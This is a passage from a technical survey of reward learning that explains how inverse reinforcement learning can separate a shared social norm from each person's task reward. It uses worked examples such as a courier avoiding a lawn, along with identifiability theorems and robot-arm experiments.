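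Real performance could be much better than this limit, but no method can avoid all mistakes. Amin and colleagues prove that an opponent can force any algorithm to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. The opponent asks about one state at a time and sets the task reward so that the remaining range for the total is centred on zero. The robot can then do little better than guess, and each round of questions only halves the ranges. For the building with 11 locations, the proof shows that the opponent can force about 5 mistakes, which is far below the upper limit.

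A robot that has stopped making mistakes hasn't necessarily learned the norm. If it only delivers ordinary parcels to the same house, it can copy the courier's first demonstration and never surprise her again. It still won't have learned whether crossing the lawn is slightly rude or unforgivable, so it could make a mistake with the first urgent parcel. Amin and colleagues show that if no possible task could produce another mistake, the reward at the centre is within ε of the true reward. But a robot that doesn't choose its tasks can't ensure that this condition is met, and a long run without mistakes may only mean that its tasks have been similar.

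They also consider a person who demonstrates single runs instead of a whole policy. The person has to start from the state where the robot went wrong, because a run from the beginning might never reach that state. For example, a courier who always keeps to the path never shows what to do once in the flower bed. The robot also has to collect a batch of these corrections before each cut, which multiplies the number of mistakes by roughly 1/ε².

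### New errands in the same building

Giving people new tasks is usually easier than changing the environment they work in. Amin and colleagues also have a theorem for the case where the learner can set any task reward but the environment stays fixed.

A policy's total reward then depends only on the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. If some pattern of rewards gives every policy the same total, the observer cannot learn from any errand how much of that pattern the person's reward contains. Suppose every run in a house starts in the hall and nobody can return there. Even a strong dislike of the hall then lowers every policy's total by the same amount, so the observer will never learn of it.

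Other patterns change the totals only slightly, and the theorem uses a diversity score to measure this. To compute it, the learner lists the time shares of each policy, subtracts the average over policies, and finds the combination of states on which the policies differ least. (The score is the smallest of the d singular values of the resulting matrix.) After a number of tasks of order d² log(d/ε), the error in the learned reward can be as small as:

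ε × √((K − 1)/2) ÷ diversity score

K is the number of policies compared. Suppose there are two, and one spends no time on the lawn while the other spends 10% of its time there. The score is 0.071, so the error in the lawn penalty can be up to ten times the tolerance. The error can be this large because getting the penalty wrong by 0.1 changes the total by only 0.01 if the robot spends a tenth of its time on the lawn.

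Once rewards can depend on actions, potential shaping, the source of the free numbers in a single task, is another pattern that adds the same amount to every policy's score. Over a whole run, the gains and penalties cancel as they did at the doorway, except for the potential of the starting state, which no policy can change. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a balance equation, in which the discounted time spent in each state must equal the discounted flow into it plus the share of runs that start there. It follows that a potential adds the same total to every policy.

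So an engineer could watch someone do a hundred different errands in the same building and still not know whether the doorway has a potential of 10.

This is compatible with the result that suitable tasks identify the reward up to a constant, for two reasons. The learner in that result can also choose the environment, and Amin and colleagues allow the normative reward to depend only on the state, which rules out most potentials. For example, with a potential of 10 on the doorway, a person in the hall gets 9 for stepping forward and 0 for staying where they are, whereas a reward that depends only on the state would be the same for both actions.

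Even this restriction does not rule out every potential. Cao and colleagues proved that, for a softmax demonstrator, a reward on states is identifiable up to a constant if and only if every non-constant potential has a different expected value at the next step for at least two actions in some state. For example, suppose every step from a corridor in a building leads into a room, and every step from a room leads into a corridor. With a discount factor of 0.9, an engineer can add 1 to the reward in every corridor and subtract 1.11 from the reward in every room without changing anyone's behaviour. If people can also stand still, they no longer have to alternate between corridors and rooms, and the ambiguity goes away.

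The ambiguity also returns if the engineer adds the previous location and action to the state to cover rules such as knocking, because a potential on the previous location is then a reward on states.

### Changing the building

If the reward depends on actions, the observer has to watch the person in another setting, where actions have different consequences or the discount factor is different. Cao and colleagues proved that two such settings are usually enough. Each setting gives its own formula for the same reward, with its own unknown value function V. Equating the two formulas gives one equation for every state and action. With 100 locations and four moves, there are 400 equations for 200 unknown values.

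Even with more equations than unknowns, the reward may not be identifiable, because many of the equations may be redundant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for this that an engineer can run. The test stacks the equations into a matrix and computes its rank, which is the number of independent equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is twice the number of states, minus one for the constant. In this building, the required rank is 199.

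The doorway example shows why a second setting helps. A potential of 10 at the doorway wouldn't affect the choices of someone with a discount factor of 0.9, but someone with a factor of 0.8 would gain 1 from every pass through it. They would therefore choose a route through the doorway 2.7 times as often as an otherwise equal route that avoids it. If they don't show this preference, the doorway doesn't have that potential.

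The settings need not differ much. Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid of 100 cells in which a move carries the agent to a random neighbouring cell 20% of the time in one environment and 40% of the time in the other. This difference was enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Using two discount factors in one grid also worked. The condition for that case is the same as for identifying a reward that depends only on the state from a single environment.

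These results assume that the total reward is the same in both settings. If the engineer knows the task reward and its weight, they can first subtract the weighted task reward from each side. If the weight is unknown, it cancels out of the equations when the task reward is the same in both settings, so they can't be used to find it. To find both the weight and the potential, the engineer therefore needs to change the task reward as well as the surroundings.

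It is hard to change the surroundings without changing the norm. Moving the courier to another street changes the walking routes, but the residents there may not mind people on their grass. It seems safer to use changes within the same community, such as a broken lift, an icy path or a relocated door. Rolland and colleagues similarly propose watching a single person adapt as one environment changes over time. But small changes can make the equations nearly redundant, and Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies then lead to large errors in the reward.

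Some parts of a norm can't be learned from demonstrations, however many settings they cover. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes something that changes independently of what the person does, such as the weather. A reward or penalty for rain doesn't affect anyone's choices, so no demonstration can reveal it. This usually doesn't matter, but suppose the state includes whether the baby next door is asleep, and couriers on foot are too quiet to affect it. Their demonstrations can't show how bad it is to wake the baby, which matters for a delivery robot with a loud motor.

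When the new environment resembles the old ones, the part of the reward that stays hidden may not matter. In another simulation, Rolland and colleagues added wind that pushes the agent in a random direction. The reward never became identifiable, but once the learner had watched experts under four wind distributions, watching more experts added nothing, and the recovered reward produced the right behaviour under any other wind distribution. Their general rule is that if watching an expert in the new environment would not narrow the candidate rewards further, every remaining candidate already leads to optimal behaviour there.

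Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward works for every small change in the dynamics, combined with any setting of the safety limits, only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. An engineer who wants a reward for all buildings therefore needs to identify the true reward up to a constant, while one who knows the next building can check whether the demonstrations cover it.

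Which environments the learner watches matters as much as how many. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows this with two grids that have the same features but different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid works in both, while teaching only in the second leaves candidate rewards that can fail in the first. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose where to watch. The learner observes the expert once in each available environment, then repeatedly returns to whichever one would add the most information. The loss from using the learned reward in these environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. In the paper's experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. It assumes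 that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so an engineer would have to list in advance everything a norm might be about.

### When the robot can only watch

Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics*, object that Amin and colleagues ask too much of the person, who has to notice each mistake and demonstrate the optimal behaviour. They also think it unrealistic to assume that the robot knows how much the person cares about each task. In their version, the robot only observes, and the total reward in task i is θ + kᵢRᵢ, where θ is the part of the reward that is the same in every task, Rᵢ is the known task reward, and kᵢ is an unknown weight that can differ between tasks.

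With these separate weights, the urgent-parcel calculation no longer gives a single penalty. Suppose the courier takes the path on 90% of ordinary deliveries and 55% of urgent ones. A penalty of 4.2 with a weight of 1 on both kinds of day fits this exactly, but so does a penalty of 3.2 with a weight of 0.5 on ordinary days and 0.75 on urgent ones. Observing a third level of urgency wouldn't help, because it would add one equation and one more unknown weight. To narrow down the penalty, the observer needs a choice within each task that no norm affects, such as the choice between two paved paths of different lengths.

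Woodworth and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by preferring simple answers. Their algorithm looks for a small θ and weights close to a preset positive value that make the person's behaviour score better than the alternatives. The required margin is larger for alternatives that differ more from what the person did, and the algorithm allows some violations but penalises them. This always produces an answer, but when the data fit a strong norm and a low task weight equally well, the answer depends on the preset value.

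In a test of the method, four people aged 20 to 24 did exercises with a robot twice a day for a working week, with 16 exercises to choose from. Before each session, the robot showed one of six pieces of advice from a physical therapist, which participants were free to ignore. This advice served as the task reward. The algorithm predicted the length of the next session better as it received data from more sessions, although the gains became smaller. It also inferred that one participant liked to stand and to exercise their back.

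The study shows that the method can be applied to real behaviour, but it gives little evidence that the method finds the right θ. Nobody knows the participants' true preferences, as the researchers acknowledge, and a model can predict how long someone exercises while splitting the reward wrongly. The preference the method found in θ, a liking for standing, is also a matter of taste rather than a norm, even though it is stable across tasks.

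### Acting on an uncertain reward

When several rewards fit the demonstrations, most reward-learning methods pick one and treat it as the truth. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead proposes keeping all the rewards that fit and choosing the action whose worst-case loss is smallest. The loss depends on what the reward is used for. In route planning, it is the difference between the best possible total reward and the total the robot gets.

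Suppose an engineer has demonstrations only of ordinary deliveries and knows that the task weight is between 0.5 and 1. A robot now has to deliver medicines, for which every minute counts three times as much. Crossing the lawn is better than taking the path by 1.8 if the weight is 1, but worse by 0.2 if it is 0.5. An engineer who happened to pick 0.5 would send the robot along the path and could lose 1.8. Crossing can lose at most 0.2, so it is the robust choice.

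Lazzati and Metelli call the worst-case loss of the best choice the *uninformativeness* of the data for that job. An engineer can use it to decide whether to collect more demonstrations. If the task weight could be anything from 0 to 1, a robot that must commit to one route would risk losing at least 1.8. If the potential at the charging dock in the doorway could be anything from −10 to 10, docking there could gain or lose as much as 9 compared with docking elsewhere. The robot risks losing 9 whichever dock it uses, so the demonstrations don't help it choose. The risk would be unlimited if the potential had no bounds.

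The method can also produce a reward for someone else to use. The safest such reward is a kind of centre of all the rewards that fit the demonstrations. It might not fit them itself, because the centre of a set can lie outside the set.

The hard part for norms is choosing the loss. The calculation for the medicines treats a needless detour and a wrongful crossing as equally bad if they reduce the reward by the same amount. Many engineers would prefer a late robot to a rude one. If a wrongful crossing counts ten times as much, the expected loss is 2.0 for crossing and 1.8 for the path, so the robot should go round.

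## Do learning algorithms recover a norm that a new agent can use?

Most of the theorems so far assume that someone can list every state of the environment. A robot arm has too many states to list, because joint angles and the positions of objects vary continuously. Engineers therefore represent the reward with a neural network and adjust it by trial and error. They can't tell whether the learned reward is right by looking at the network, but they can run a *transfer test*, in which they freeze the reward, train a new agent on it from scratch, preferably in a new task, and see whether the intended behaviour appears.

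### A classifier that produces a reward

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that much of the later work builds on. *Adversarial IRL* trains an agent alongside a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates the probability D that an action came from the demonstrator and not from the agent. Training repeats four steps:

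1. Run the agent and record what it does.
2. Train the discriminator on the agent's records and the demonstrations.
3. Give each of the agent's actions a score of ln D − ln(1 − D), which is positive if the action looks more like the demonstrator's.
4. Use the scores as rewards to improve the agent.

Suppose the agent initially chooses routes only by walking time, so it takes the path on 12% of deliveries, while the courier takes it on 90%. A well-trained discriminator then gives a delivery by the path an 88% chance of being the courier's and a delivery across the lawn a 10% chance. The scores are 2.0 for the path and −2.2 for the lawn, so the agent starts to use the path more. Once it takes the path on 90% of deliveries, a well-trained discriminator gives both routes a 50% chance, and both scores are zero.

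A score of zero for everything can't train another agent. Fu and colleagues make this objection to an earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which produces only a policy. Their own method gets round the problem by building the agent's action probabilities into the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) ÷ (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

Here π is the agent's policy and f is the network that learns. The score is f − ln π, so maximising it over a whole run means maximising f plus an entropy bonus, as a softmax demonstrator would. When training ends and D is 50% everywhere, f equals ln π. The scores are then all zero, but f is still −0.105 for the path and −2.303 for the lawn.

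These are the trivial estimator's values, and they have the same defect: in a longer task, f also includes later consequences, such as the queue at the end of a corridor. To remove it, Fu and colleagues split f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The network g is the reward and can depend only on the state, while h is a potential that can absorb the consequences. If outcomes are deterministic and states are suitably linked, g provably matches, up to a constant, a true reward that depends only on the state.

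They tested g on new agents in changed environments. In the first test, they moved the opening in a maze wall from the left to the right, and the agent had to reach a goal. New agents consistently reached it only when trained on the state-only reward. Rewards that could depend on actions sent them along the old, blocked route. In the second test, the demonstrator was a simulated four-legged "ant", and the new agent had the same body with two legs shrunk and disabled. Trained on g, it turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 for an agent trained on the true reward. Agents trained with the alternative methods didn't move forward at all.

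The state-only version performs worse when the true reward depends on actions. In plain imitation of a simulated running "cheetah" whose reward includes its actions, it scored 892, while the unrestricted version scored 1,840. An engineer may therefore be unable to use the version that transfers best for norms that depend on actions, such as knocking before opening a door.

### Putting the task reward inside the discriminator

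Glazer and colleagues start from adversarial IRL but assume that the engineer already knows the task reward. They add it to f inside the discriminator:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f + task reward) ÷ (exp(f + task reward) + π(a | s))

In the discriminator, f now has to account only for the part of the behaviour that the task reward doesn't explain. When there are several tasks, each has its own agent and known task reward, but all the discriminators share a single f. For each task in turn, the algorithm updates f on that task's demonstrations, then trains that task's agent on the task reward plus f.

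At first f is random, and they found that adding it at full strength made the agents worse at the task. During this phase they scale f by the fraction of the maximum task reward that the agent earns, so f has little effect until the agent makes progress. New agents in the transfer test get the task reward plus f, without this scaling.

With one task, perfect training would make f equal to ln π minus the task reward. This gives the same arbitrary levels as before, 2.895 for the path and −1.303 for the lawn.

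A second task constrains the levels. On urgent deliveries, when the courier takes the path 55% of the time, f would have to be 5.400 for the path and 1.203 for the lawn. A network with no input for urgency can't output both tasks' pairs of numbers, but it can get the difference between path and lawn right in both. In longer jobs the levels reflect how good each state is for the task, so sharing f across tasks makes it harder for the network to store those task values in f, which should be the norm. It can still store their average, which is a potential, and no number of errands in one building would reveal that. If the state shows which task is under way, a large network could fit each task separately.

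### One task, several targets, several tasks

Their experiments use Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a drawer or reaching past a wall. Meta-World has no norms, so they invented two that don't depend on the task. The first is for the tip of the arm to move at a speed of 0.8, and the second is for the sizes of the action's components to add up to 3. To get demonstrations, they trained simulated experts on the task reward plus a reward for following one of the norms.

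The first experiment used one task with one target position, and 60,000 recorded runs of the expert. The agent that trained alongside the discriminator learned the desired speed. A new agent trained on the learned reward, in the same task with the same target, completed the task every time but didn't move at the desired speed. The learned reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one.

The ambiguity in the reward can't explain this failure, because it doesn't affect behaviour while the task and the environment stay the same. Training must therefore have left f wrong somewhere that affected the new agent's behaviour. The retraining is stronger evidence of this than the correlation, because an f that differs from the true normative reward only by a potential could correlate poorly with it and still produce the right behaviour.

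*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) investigates why rewards fail this way. Its rewards are learned from a simulated judge's choices between pairs of short clips, but the set-up is similar because an agent and a reward train together. In one environment, an agent earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The agents that trained with the reward mostly stayed inside, so the reward network had little data about the outer room and arbitrarily gave some places there high scores. New agents were about as likely to do substantially worse than the originals as to do better, and some earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, the errors partly cancelled, and every new agent did at least as well as the original.

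They also varied how long the agent trained between rounds of comparisons, using the simulated cheetah. More training produced a better original agent but a worse reward for training new ones. After the longer training, nearly all the clips showed good running, so the network had little data on the clumsy movements that a new agent starts with. Something similar probably happens in adversarial IRL. Towards the end of training, the discriminator gets its data from an agent that already moves at the right speed, so nothing keeps its scores accurate for an agent that doesn't.

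*Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (2025) goes further, stating that the reward from a converged discriminator can't directly train a new policy from scratch because it is tied to the policy trained alongside it. This seems too strong, since Fu and colleagues did train new agents from scratch in the maze and with the disabled ant. McKinney and colleagues describe another IRL method whose retrained agents matched the expert. The algorithm that trains the new agent may matter too, and *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a hybrid of training methods to improve transfer.

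An engineer could instead choose the reward by its effect on training. *Learning Generalizable Reward Functions from Demonstrations* (2023) adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations better. In difficult new settings, its rewards led to more than twice the success rate of the baselines. The method addresses the fragility, but it learns a single reward for the whole behaviour and so does not separate the norm from the task.

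Glazer and colleagues next used five targets for the same task, such as five positions of the drawer, with 10,000 expert runs on each. They repeated this for five tasks. New agents now reached 82 to 93% of the desired speed on new targets in the task the reward came from, but only 20 to 50% in other tasks.

An agent trained with no normative reward reached 40% of the desired speed in the paper's final test, so the rewards from one task apparently didn't help in the next. The results for action size look similar. New agents reached 43 to 63% of the desired size in other tasks, and an agent with only the task reward reached 52% in the final test. This failure is striking because the rule about action size doesn't depend on the state, so a network that had learned it could have ignored the drawers and walls.

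For the final experiment, they trained f on six tasks with five targets each, and then trained new agents on a task that was not among the six:

| Agent | Speed (desired: 0.8) | Success | Action size (desired: 3) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, trained on the true rewards | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
| Adversarial IRL without the split | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |
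| Task reward plus learned normative reward | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |

The learned reward closed about 76% of the gap in speed between the agent with no norm and the expert, and about 86% of the gap in action size. Its correlation with the true reward rose to 0.88 for speed and was 0.81 for action size. The version without the split, which learned a combined reward for each task, did worse than the agent with no norm, even though it also had demonstrations of the new task.

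The experiments don't show why several tasks help. The shared network may be unable to store the values of any particular task. Agents doing six tasks may also visit many more states, which would leave fewer states with arbitrary scores. More data of the same kind was not enough, since training on 60,000 runs of one task had failed.

The rules in these experiments are also much simpler than real norms, because a constant speed applies everywhere, while a rule about slowing down near people depends on who is there and what they are doing. An average speed close to the target doesn't show that the arm kept to it throughout. The experts were softmax agents whose reward was exactly the task reward plus the norm, so the engineer's assumptions were correct by construction, including a task weight of one. With people, the weight would be unknown and the task description would have gaps. A preference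 for moving at 0.8 could equally represent a habit, and f would have included any habit that the experts showed in all six tasks.

Other methods learn constraints instead of a reward. A hard constraint can't express a mild concern such as saving electricity. The method in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, by Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, also learns soft constraints, which an agent can break in an emergency.

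### Does the task count twice?

Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also combines a learned reward with a known one, but adds the known reward outside the discriminator. The discriminator has the same form as in adversarial IRL, with no task reward in it, and the agent maximises:

λ × (f − ln π) + (1 − λ) × primary reward

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the demonstrations count. Peschl tested this in a small simulated warehouse on fire. The robot's primary goal is to spend time on one particular tile, which could stand for calling the fire brigade. Lost workers wander about, and the robot can save them by moving onto their squares within 100 steps. In ten human demonstrations, someone goes after the workers and largely ignores the tile. With λ at 0.1, the robot saved people and still spent time on the tile.

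The demonstrators' neglect of the tile matters. If they had pursued the primary goal too, f would already contain it, and the formula would add it again. The courier shows how large the effect can be. For a single choice, Peschl's formula leads to this policy:

probability of an action ∝ demonstrator's probability × exp((1 − λ)/λ × primary reward)

Suppose λ is 0.5, which gives the two parts equal weight. The courier's log-odds of taking the path are 2.2, which already includes a reduction of 2 because the lawn is quicker. Adding the task reward subtracts another 2, so the robot takes the path on 55% of deliveries, the courier's rate for urgent parcels, instead of 90%. With λ at 0.1, the task reward counts nine times on top of what the demonstrations already include, and the robot essentially never takes the path.

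If the courier had not cared about saving time, she would have taken the path 98.5% of the time because of the norm alone. Adding the task reward would then make the robot take the path 90% of the time, which is correct. So the method double-counts the task unless the demonstrators ignored it.

Tuning λ can hide the double count in the original task, but it can't remove the old goal from f. If the robot's new job is to collect parcels from houses and take them to the van, the learned reward still favours carrying them to the door. Peschl presents it as an advantage that the demonstrations need not pursue the primary goal, which is true when someone can stage them. But a log of people at work shows them pursuing the task and respecting the norms at the same time. Glazer and colleagues' version suits such a log better, because putting the task reward inside the discriminator subtracts it before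 anyone adds it back.

The warehouse experiment also doesn't test transfer, because the robot trained alongside the discriminator and Peschl didn't train a second robot on the result. Saving people in that experiment looks more like a second goal than a rule about how to pursue the first.

Some methods do not separate the norm from the task. Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, taught a simulated robot to get through a narrow doorway when a person is coming the other way. From 15 human demonstrations, a network learned to map rewards around the door and update the map as the person moves. The network takes the robot's goal as an input, so an engineer can send the robot somewhere else without retraining. The robot learned to give way and avoid deadlock. But each map combines progress towards the goal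 with courtesy towards the person, so an engineer who wanted the robot to hurry with urgent medicines would have no separate task term to increase.

### Learning only a correction

Two methods from 2025 learn an addition to a known reward from people's judgements instead of demonstrations. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) divides the true reward of a robot's task into a prior, which the engineer supplies, and a learned residual. People compare pairs of clips, and the method looks for the residual that, when added to the prior, makes their choices most likely. This avoids the double count because the formula already includes the prior when the method learns the residual.

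The residual network recovers whatever the prior reward left out of that task, including penalties for things such as soft ground. It also receives the value of the prior reward as an input. This probably helps it correct a bad prior, but it also lets the correction depend on how the task is going, which is undesirable in a norm that an engineer wants to move to another task.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to learn an additive correction to a reward known to be flawed. In a form of transfer test, new agents with different random starting points trained on the repaired reward and generally did well. In a simulated pandemic, training them for longer than the repair had taken improved the results. The paper still recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as the repair used, because the correction may not hold up under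 longer training. This limits the correction's use for norms, since a robot that keeps learning on the job will train for far more steps than that. The new agents also did the same task as the old ones, so the test does not show whether the correction would carry over to a different task.

According to *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, a 2021 method called IQ-Learn learns soft values from demonstrations without a discriminator, which makes training more stable. But subtracting the task's values from the total values doesn't give the norm's values. At the garden gate, V is −0.87 for someone with only the task reward and 0.01 for someone with only the norm, yet it is −2.90 for the courier, who has both. The values don't add up because the norm makes her give up the route that the task favours. An engineer can instead convert the total values to rewards and then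 subtract the task reward, but this doesn't remove the ambiguity about V.

### What people leave undisturbed

All these methods need somebody to record people's actions or ask for their opinions. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, instead infer preferences from the state of the environment when the robot arrives. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is intact even though she has been walking around the room, so she has presumably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

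*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a clean carpet next to a paved path to the same goal, an example close to the courier's lawn. Suppose the robot sees a newly laid lawn without footprints and knows that a courier has made three deliveries since. A courier who cared only about time would have had a 0.2% chance of keeping off the grass all three times, compared with 73% for a courier with the norm. The absence of footprints therefore favours the norm by a factor of more than 400, although a habit of taking the path would explain it just as well. If the robot didn't know how many deliveries there were, it would learn very little.

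Shah and colleagues' algorithm works the same way over many steps. For a candidate reward, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state, assuming Alice was a softmax demonstrator with that reward. It then adjusts the reward to make the present state as likely as possible. The robot must know how the environment works to tell what took effort. For example, it must know that a vase gets dusty whatever Alice wants but stays intact only if she is careful.

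The robot then maximises the inferred reward plus λ times the reward for its own task. Shah and colleagues tried this in five small grid worlds and compared it with two simpler methods, one that penalises any change and one that penalises making states harder to reach. All three avoided the vase. The methods differed when Alice wanted something to change. In one world, a toy train stops unless somebody gives it a new battery, and the robot's task reward doesn't include the train. Both simpler methods treated using up a battery as damage and let the train stop. The robot with the inferred reward saw that one of the two batteries was gone and the train was running, so it kept the train supplied.

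The algorithm also inferred that Alice dislikes batteries, since wanting fewer batteries explains the missing one almost as well as wanting the train to run. This did no harm in the test, but in a house without a train it could lead a robot to throw the batteries away. In the room with the vase, the algorithm gave carpets a small positive reward because Alice's route to her own door usually crosses them. This is the double-counting problem again, except that the robot adds Alice's task to its own. Shah and colleagues also tuned λ for each method against the true reward, which an engineer in a real house would not have.

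In the fifth world, the vase stands far from any route Alice would take. It would have stayed intact whether or not she cared about it, so the algorithm infers almost no penalty for breaking it. The robot's route goes through the vase, and the robot breaks it. Both simpler methods do better here because they protect everything by default. The failure depends on the algorithm knowing where Alice started. If she could have started anywhere, some of her possible routes would have passed the vase, and its survival would again be evidence that she cared about it.

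Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, extended the idea to simulated robots, whose possible pasts can't all be listed. Their algorithm trains one network to predict which action came before a given state, and another to predict the previous state. It runs these backwards from the present to infer what the demonstrator did. It then simulates forwards from the past state it reaches, using the behaviour that the current candidate reward would produce, and changes the reward to bring the two closer together. The simulated robot could learn to balance on its front leg like a cheetah from a single snapshot of the skill.

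The algorithm has no term for a known task, so it recovers a reward for everything the cheetah was doing. It makes the inference possible in larger environments but does not separate norms from goals. Lindner and colleagues also point out that a room may be messy because its owner is too busy to clean it, in which case the mess is poor evidence of what he wants. The present state also gives no evidence of conduct that leaves no trace, such as whether people gave way to each other in a corridor.

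Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, acknowledge that the inferred reward will conflict with the specified one, and that ideally the robot would then ask Alice what to do. As a next step, they suggest splitting the inferred reward into the task Alice was doing and a "frame", which covers what she wants to keep unchanged. The robot would add only the frame to its own task reward. To find the frame, they propose observing either one person whose tasks change over time, as in Glazer and colleagues' experiments, or many people who each have their own task but share a frame.

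## What does comparing people with different goals add?

A norm that many people share should be easiest to identify when their goals differ. In *Do as the Romans Do*, Chang, Kyi and colleagues (2026) describe a robot at a busy crossing. The pedestrians are heading to different places and cross in different directions, but they all obey the signal. The robot can therefore work out that the signal matters without knowing where anyone is going. The premise is that people have different goals but share norms, so whatever everyone does regardless of their goal is evidence of a norm.

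Watching several people can rule out explanations that watching one person cannot, however many tasks she does, such as a courier's bad experience with a dog or her dislike of wet shoes. Other people probably don't have the same history or tastes. Suppose one person in ten would go round a given lawn out of personal habit. If five people all go round it, and their habits are independent, the chance of habit producing all five detours is 1 in 100,000. If the same dog chased all five, their habits are not independent and the calculation doesn't apply.

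People with different goals also visit more places between them. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, look for constraints that hold in any task, such as not breaking plates in a kitchen. Their method is given the reward for each task and forbids actions that would have earned more than the expert's did. With only one task, such methods tend to forbid everything the expert didn't do. If a courier never goes near the garden shed, the shed may end up off limits. Adding a gardener's records shows that the shed is allowed, but places that nobody had a reason to visit may still be forbidden. Kim and colleagues also give a condition under which the constraint is identifiable. For a building with 100 locations and four moves at each, the condition requires 400 distinct expert policies, each from an expert who could have earned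 more without the constraint.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this on a small grid. Half of the simulated travellers liked walking on grass, half liked rocks, and none could enter water. The method sorts their unlabelled routes into groups by taste, then marks a tile as forbidden if nobody visited it and forbidding it makes the recorded routes more likely. It found 95.5% of the forbidden tiles, and 86.9% of the tiles it marked were in fact forbidden. The wrongly marked tiles were ordinary ones that neither group crossed. Treating all the travellers as one group gave 93.5% and 85.7%, so modelling their tastes separately improved the results only slightly.

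### Three people at the garden gate

Suppose three people cross the same garden, and the norm lowers the value of crossing the lawn by 4.2 for each of them. The courier gains 2 by taking the shorter route across the lawn. A meter reader is in more of a hurry, so each minute counts double for him and he gains 4. A neighbour is out for a stroll and values each extra minute at 0.5, so the path is better for her by 1 even without the norm. With the norm included, the path is better by 2.2 for the courier, 0.2 for the meter reader and 5.2 for the neighbour.

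An observer who knows all three goals can subtract them and get a residual of 4.2 each time. If the observer had missed a cost such as soft ground, the residual would instead be larger for the person in more of a hurry, as with the urgent deliveries.

An observer who doesn't know the goals has three totals and wants four numbers, one for the shared part and one for each person. Any value for the shared part fits the totals, because the personal parts can make up the difference. The average of the totals is 2.5, which is too low because these people gain an average of 1.7 by saving time. Adding people doesn't help, since each new total brings another unknown personal part. In the building with 100 locations and four moves, the split leaves 400 free numbers even if the observer knows everyone's total reward exactly. When the task reward and its weight were known, one person's demonstrations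 left 100 free numbers.

### How GRID splits the reward

General Reward Inference and Disentanglement (GRID), the method that Chang and colleagues propose, makes this split with neural networks. Its data are lists of who acted, in what state, with what action and for what reward. One network outputs a general reward G that depends only on the state and the action. Another outputs a specific reward S that also depends on a short list of numbers describing the person, which the method learns. Training combines three losses, which are penalties that it tries to make small:

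- The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between G + S and the person's actual reward.
- The embedding loss measures how badly a third network guesses the person's numbers from the state, the action and the predicted reward. It keeps the specific part informative about who is acting.
- The emphasis loss is −exp(G) ÷ (exp(G) + exp(S)), which falls as G rises above S. Its purpose is to make the general part account for most of the reward.

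The specific network is also deliberately small. Its hidden layers have 4 or 64 units, depending on the experiment, while those of the general network have 1,024.

The simplest test uses three invented reward functions, cos x + x, cos x, and cos x − x. GRID put the cosine, shifted by a constant, in the general part and the three straight lines in the specific part. This is the split its designers intended, but a general part of cos x + x with specific parts of 0, −x and −2x, which are also straight lines, would give an equally low reconstruction loss.

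Chang and colleagues then removed the safeguards. With a specific network as large as the general one and no emphasis loss, the general part collapsed to zero everywhere and the specific part reproduced each person's whole reward. When they restored the emphasis loss but kept the large network, the general part recovered some of the cosine and the specific part learned the rest. The data were the same each time, so the results differed because of the designer's preference for a large general part and simple specific ones.

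A small specific network suits the test because the personal parts are straight lines. For norms, this preference for simple personal parts could easily be wrong. A courier's goal may involve forty addresses, which a small network would have trouble storing, while the rule about lawns fits in four words.

The emphasis loss also seems poorly suited to prohibitions. If every agent loses 5 for stepping on lava, the loss is −0.007 when the general part contains this penalty and −0.993 when the specific part does. Since training lowers the loss, this term on its own would push a shared penalty into the specific parts. In a test on a small map where three agents collected wood, stone or diamonds, the lava penalty still ended up in the general part. Something else must have outweighed the emphasis loss, most likely the limit on the size of the specific network.

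### Driving on the shared part alone

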